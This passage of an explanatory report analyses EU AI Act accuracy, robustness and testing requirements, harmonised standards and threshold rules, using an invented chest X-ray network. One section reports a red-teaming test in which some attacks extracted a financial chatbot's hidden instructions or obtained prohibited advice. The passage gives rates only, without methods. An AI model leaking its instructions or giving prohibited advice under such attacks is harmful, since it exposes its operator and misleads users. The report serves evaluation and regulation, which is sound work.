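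Supporters reply that these faults can be corrected. An independent assessor can write the opposing case, and the maker can be required to list every known objection and answer it. Haddon-Cave himself proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers. A fixed list of tests is also biased, because a maker can design a product to pass those tests and ignore whatever the list omits. With a written argument, an outsider can at least see which step to challenge, such as the fourth claim for the X-ray network.

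The reply is convincing only where the assessor has the skill, time and access to find what the maker left out. The UN rules give authorities the power to review and audit, but that doesn't ensure they have the experts to do it. Leveson also pointed out that hardly anyone had compared safety cases with other forms of regulation, so there was no real evidence about which prevents more accidents.

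## What the EU AI Act and technical standards can require

The EU AI Act sets no minimum figure for the accuracy or robustness of high-risk systems. It also gives authorities no standard for comparison, whereas the UN rules on driverless vehicles use a competent and careful human driver. The Act's accuracy and robustness requirements are in Article 15, and its testing rules are in Article 9.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

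Under Article 15(1), the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" and stay consistent over the system's whole life. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These criteria do not settle what sensitivity the invented X-ray network needs. Its maker could argue that 95 per cent is appropriate because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, while a patients' group could argue for 99 per cent because a rival product achieves it.

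Paragraph 2 concerns the Commission, which has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Paragraph 3 requires makers to declare accuracy levels and the measures used in the instructions for use. Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity, and to known circumstances that could lower the declared levels. The maker of the X-ray network would declare a sensitivity of 97 per cent and warn against using the network with other scanners. But the Act doesn't require a confidence interval. A rival whose network flagged 32 of 33 collapses could also declare 97 per cent, although its interval would run from about 85 to 99 per cent.

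Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and makers may use backups to achieve this. Taken literally, "as possible" sets no end point, because a tester can always run one more search. A maker will therefore probably rely on the word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 to justify stopping. Paragraph 4 also requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to prevent feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a hospital retrained the X-ray network on the network's own answers, every collapsed lung it had missed would enter the training data as a healthy one.

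Paragraph 5 deals with deliberate attacks and requires makers, where appropriate, to take measures against manipulated training data, adversarial examples and several other threats. Random noise from an ageing scanner falls under paragraph 4, but the same change made on purpose falls under paragraph 5. The invented maker's noise clause is relevant to both paragraphs because it applies whatever causes the change.

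Under an amending regulation from July 2026, systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, now count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and it doesn't help the maker of the X-ray network, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### Tests and acceptable risk under Article 9

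Article 9 requires makers to manage risks throughout a system's life, partly through testing. Under paragraph 8, they must test the system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A maker therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the result. But the Act doesn't require the maker to register it with anyone, so an assessor has to look for dated records.

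The paragraph in the Act also does not specify whether the measured value or the lower end of its confidence interval must exceed the threshold. In the X-ray network's first accuracy test, the measured sensitivity of 97 per cent exceeded the 95 per cent threshold, but the lower end of its Wilson interval did not.

Paragraph 5 allows some risk to remain. The maker first has to reduce risks through the design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and finally give users the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. For the X-ray network, which misses three collapses in 10,000 X-rays, the maker would have to try to lower that number, then rely on the rule that a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours, and then tell the radiologists which collapses the network tends to miss.

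The Act doesn't specify who judges the remaining risk, but in practice the maker judges it first. For some products, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess products) then reviews the maker's judgement. Testing before release can therefore be legally complete even though failures remain, provided the system meets thresholds that the maker has mostly set itself.

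### How a standard acquires legal force

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a system that meets such a standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) notes that this presumption of conformity applies only once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Commission's request for the AI standards, a maker who follows only part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements that part covers.

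Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, say that following a cited standard shifts the burden of evidence. A maker who does so can refer to a shared method instead of justifying each part of its own. The maker must still obey the law, and an authority can still show that a product breaks it. Standards are voluntary, so a maker may also use other methods and justify them.

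Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on it. An annex to each standard lists which clauses support which provisions of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague list weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely. The Commission checks the finished standard and decides whether to cite it.

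If this process fails, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications. It can do so if no citation is likely within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have, for example, rejected its request, missed the deadline or delivered a standard that doesn't fulfil the request. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a maker who doesn't follow the specifications has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

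### Which rules and standards are in place

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruitment screener, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, such as the X-ray network.

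Three details of the regulation affect how much testing the Act will actually require:

- Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.)
- Where product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Articles 9 and 15. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which, so medical-device law could replace part of Article 15 for the X-ray network.
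- Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards do without an outside assessment. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, they may use this option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements.

Under the last of these rules, a missing robustness standard can decide whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

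The Commission has cited one standard so far, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act and as "not specific to any sector". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, a maker that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, which covers quality management. Following it therefore creates no presumption that the maker's network is accurate or robust.

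CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of the draft standard prEN 18229. The German standards body DIN now lists them as separate projects. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* assigns accuracy to part 4, and a matching entry assigns robustness to part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, just under 16 months before the first of the new deadlines. After the committee writes the standards, it still needs time for comments and a vote, and the Commission needs time for its review.

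### Who decides what a standard contains

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission which organisations the experts in JTC 21 work for. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing this. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate JTC 21's work.

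In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the result, but it described standardisation as a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials take part in JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the correct procedure and fits the law. Member states or the European Parliament can still object after a standard has been cited.

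The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports the outcome of 27 November, in which Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. The request matters for accuracy and robustness because a technical choice can help makers and leave patients worse off. If a committee decided that 100 collapses are enough for an accuracy test, makers would save a lot of money, but hospitals would get much less certain figures. Anyone judging that decision would want to know how many committee members work for makers.

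### What the ISO/IEC standards ask a tester to do

The international bodies ISO and IEC have their own standards for testing AI. These give a presumption of conformity only if CEN and CENELEC adopt them and the Commission cites them, but they show what a detailed testing standard can contain.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, describes a cycle in which testers state a robustness goal, plan and run the tests, analyse the results, and decide whether they have reached the goal. It sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs, and distinguishes four kinds of property:

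- Stability: the network's decision stays the same throughout a region. The invented noise clause is an example.
- Sensitivity: the output changes by no more than a stated amount within a region. (This has nothing to do with the share of collapsed lungs that a network flags.)
- Relevance: the inputs that most influence the output make sense to an expert. A radiologist would object if the network relied on a letter printed in the corner of the X-ray.
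- Reachability: a system controlled by the network can or cannot get into a given state, such as a collision.

Part 3 deals with statistical methods, which suit properties that hold for most inputs but not all.

Under ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers the accuracy of classifiers, testers should keep test data separate from training data, check that the data represent the intended use, document how they obtained the correct labels, and choose measures that suit the task. Testers comparing two classifiers should also check whether the difference in results could be due to chance. Two testers who followed it would probably report the X-ray network's sensitivity in comparable ways, but the standard does not specify whether 97 per cent is good enough.

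The ISO/IEC 42119 series applies general software-testing standards to AI. Part 2 gives an overview of risk-based testing, in which testers identify what could go wrong with the data, the model and the complete system, then select tests for the most serious risks. Other parts cover verification and validation, red teaming (searching for failures as an attacker would), and systems that answer text prompts with text.

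A tester can therefore follow all three sets of documents and still have no pass mark. For a property such as stability, the tester must also choose the region of inputs to test, and the earlier example of the faint line on the X-ray showed how much that choice matters.

### Sector thresholds and the power of the maker

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards are right to leave out numerical thresholds, because AI is usually one component of a larger system and the harm from an error depends on the rest of that system. A miss rate that is tolerable in moderating online content would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify methods, documents and forms of evidence, and that a "profile" for each sector add the thresholds. A clinical profile could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated disease frequencies, and require calibrated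 scores for each patient group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits, so that laboratories could reuse their tools.

They also want standards to define reproducibility in a way that suits AI. Two runs need not give identical outputs, but the measured properties must stay stable when testers vary the conditions in controlled ways. Makers would report confidence intervals and supply a test environment that others can run. Makers might also have to publish a list of functions and interactions they have not yet tested, and a schedule for testing them. The list would be particularly useful to a hospital, because a report of successful tests rarely shows what the maker left out.

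One objection is that until someone writes the profiles, a process standard lets each maker choose its own numbers. Suppose one maker considers a sensitivity of 80 per cent appropriate and another 97 per cent. If the European accuracy standard does not specify a sufficient level, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, both could document their reasons and claim the presumption of conformity. The company that gains from a low threshold would then set it, and a standard meant to help authorities would make their objections to that threshold harder to sustain.

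Defenders can reply that a single accuracy threshold for all medical software would be worse, because programs with different uses need different levels of accuracy. This is a good argument against a threshold in a general standard, but not against thresholds in a profile for chest X-rays. The amending regulation could lead to such profiles, because it requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with both the AI Act and the relevant product law. A joint standard for medical devices could include thresholds, although the regulation does not require them.

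### A formula for a declared threshold

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that makers derive a threshold openly while the law provides none. Their program contains 43 automatic checks based mainly on Articles 8 to 15 and runs them when a company changes its AI system. For robustness, it calculates

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerance)

The claimed level is the pass rate that the maker states in the system's technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest acceptable drop below that level. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the maker of a chatbot claims 0.92 and sets the tolerance at 0.03 and the floor at 0.85. Subtracting the tolerance gives 0.89, which is above the floor, so the chatbot has to pass 89 per cent of the tests. The program records all three numbers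 and their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

A maker can influence the result through the claim.

| Claimed level | Claimed level minus 0.03 | Threshold | Result for a system that passes 87% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Fails |
| 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Fails |
| 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Passes |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | Passes |

The formula penalises ambitious claims, but a maker who claims little only has to reach the floor. The real protection therefore comes from the floor, and for now the maker chooses the benchmark used to set it. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their method makes the subjective choice visible but does not remove it.

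The check also does not account for chance. With 200 test attacks, a threshold of 0.89 requires the system to withstand at least 178. A system that withstands 86 per cent of such attacks in the long run would still pass about 13 per cent of the time. The system would have to withstand at least 187 for a two-sided Wilson interval to show that its true rate exceeds 0.89, and that result would apply only to attacks like the 200 tested.

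Paul and Nandy tried the program on a chatbot that gives financial advice. In a test with 200 attacks, 23 per cent extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 per cent obtained prohibited advice. At a threshold of 0.89, the chatbot would fail on hidden instructions, where it withstood 77 per cent of attacks, but pass on prohibited advice, where it withstood 92 per cent. Paul and Nandy report that both results missed their own threshold, which was presumably stricter. The example also suggests that a maker should set a separate threshold for each kind of failure, because prohibited advice could do far more harm than leaked instructions.

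The program found all eight problems that a manual audit of the chatbot had found, and the work took 18 hours instead of 72. The saving is promising, but the evaluation covered only two systems, and a passing result shows only that a system met the checks somebody wrote.

### Five kinds of rule

A regulator who finds "appropriate" too vague can write at least five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example for the X-ray network | What it can guarantee | How a maker can game it | Where it fits |
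|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Sensitivity is at least 95 per cent | A minimum level, with stated confidence, for patients like those in the test | Exclude difficult patients | Common tasks with agreed right answers |
| Fixed test method | Every maker's network reads the same 1,000 X-rays | Results that buyers can compare | Train the network for this test | Known hazards that a laboratory can reproduce |
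| Duty to declare measured levels | The instructions state the sensitivity and its interval | A claim that others can check, but no minimum level | Choose a flattering measure, or claim less than the system achieves | Markets with expert buyers |
| Proof for a narrow property | No permitted change in brightness removes the flag from any named X-ray | No exceptions within the stated region | Choose a tiny region or easy images | Few varying inputs, or simple software around the network |
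| Duty of process and monitoring | The maker labels a random sample every month and investigates any fall in sensitivity | A record of who checked what, but no minimum level | Produce paperwork, or set the alarm level too low | Systems that change, and tasks that nobody can define precisely |

Requiring a minimum sensitivity can reduce the benefit to patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs can stand for the X-ray and 200 have to lie in bed. The network flags 780 of the standing patients and 150 of those in bed, which is 93 per cent overall and below the required 95 per cent. If the maker restricts the network to standing patients, its sensitivity rises to 97.5 per cent and it passes. The restriction is legitimate if the hospital's software enforces it. But the network now flags 780 collapses instead of 930, and the patients it no longer helps are probably the sickest.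 A regulator can prevent this by specifying which patients the network must cover as well as the sensitivity it must reach.

Fixed tests become less reliable once their contents enter training data, as happened with some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A notified body could keep its test X-rays secret and replace some of them every year. It would then also have to run older networks on the new images to find out whether a change in scores came from the networks or the images.

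Declared accuracy levels help a hospital only if makers measure the same thing. One maker may report sensitivity for large collapses and another for all collapses. A maker that declares a cautious level can also let quality decline. If the maker of the X-ray network declared 90 per cent sensitivity, the network's sensitivity could fall from 97 to 90 per cent without making the declaration false. Declarations are therefore more useful when a standard specifies the measure and requires an interval.

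A proof is the only one of the five that can rule out every exception, but the regulator has to choose a property worth proving. Requiring proofs for ordinary X-rays could push makers towards networks that are easier to verify but worse at finding small collapses. It would make more sense to require a proof that the hospital's software never sends a child's X-ray to the network, because engineers can state that property exactly and check it without reasoning about the network's weights.

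Process and monitoring rules can catch changes made after testing ends. In Paul and Nandy's example, a company rebuilt a chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The network's weights had not changed, and the company had not reassessed the system. Under Article 43, only a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, and it is doubtful whether new documents count as one. Paul and Nandy's program requires a reassessment whenever the collection differs from the one the company originally assessed.

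Monitoring rules also need to specify a sample size, or companies could choose one too small to detect a fall in quality. The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4 per cent, which Paul and Nandy's program rated as far too few. The number of answers reviewed matters more than the percentage. If 5 per cent of the answers are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one, whether the chatbot gives 12,000 answers a day or 12 million. But one bad answer doesn't show whether quality has fallen, and detecting a rise in bad answers from 3 to 5 per cent would take a much larger sample.
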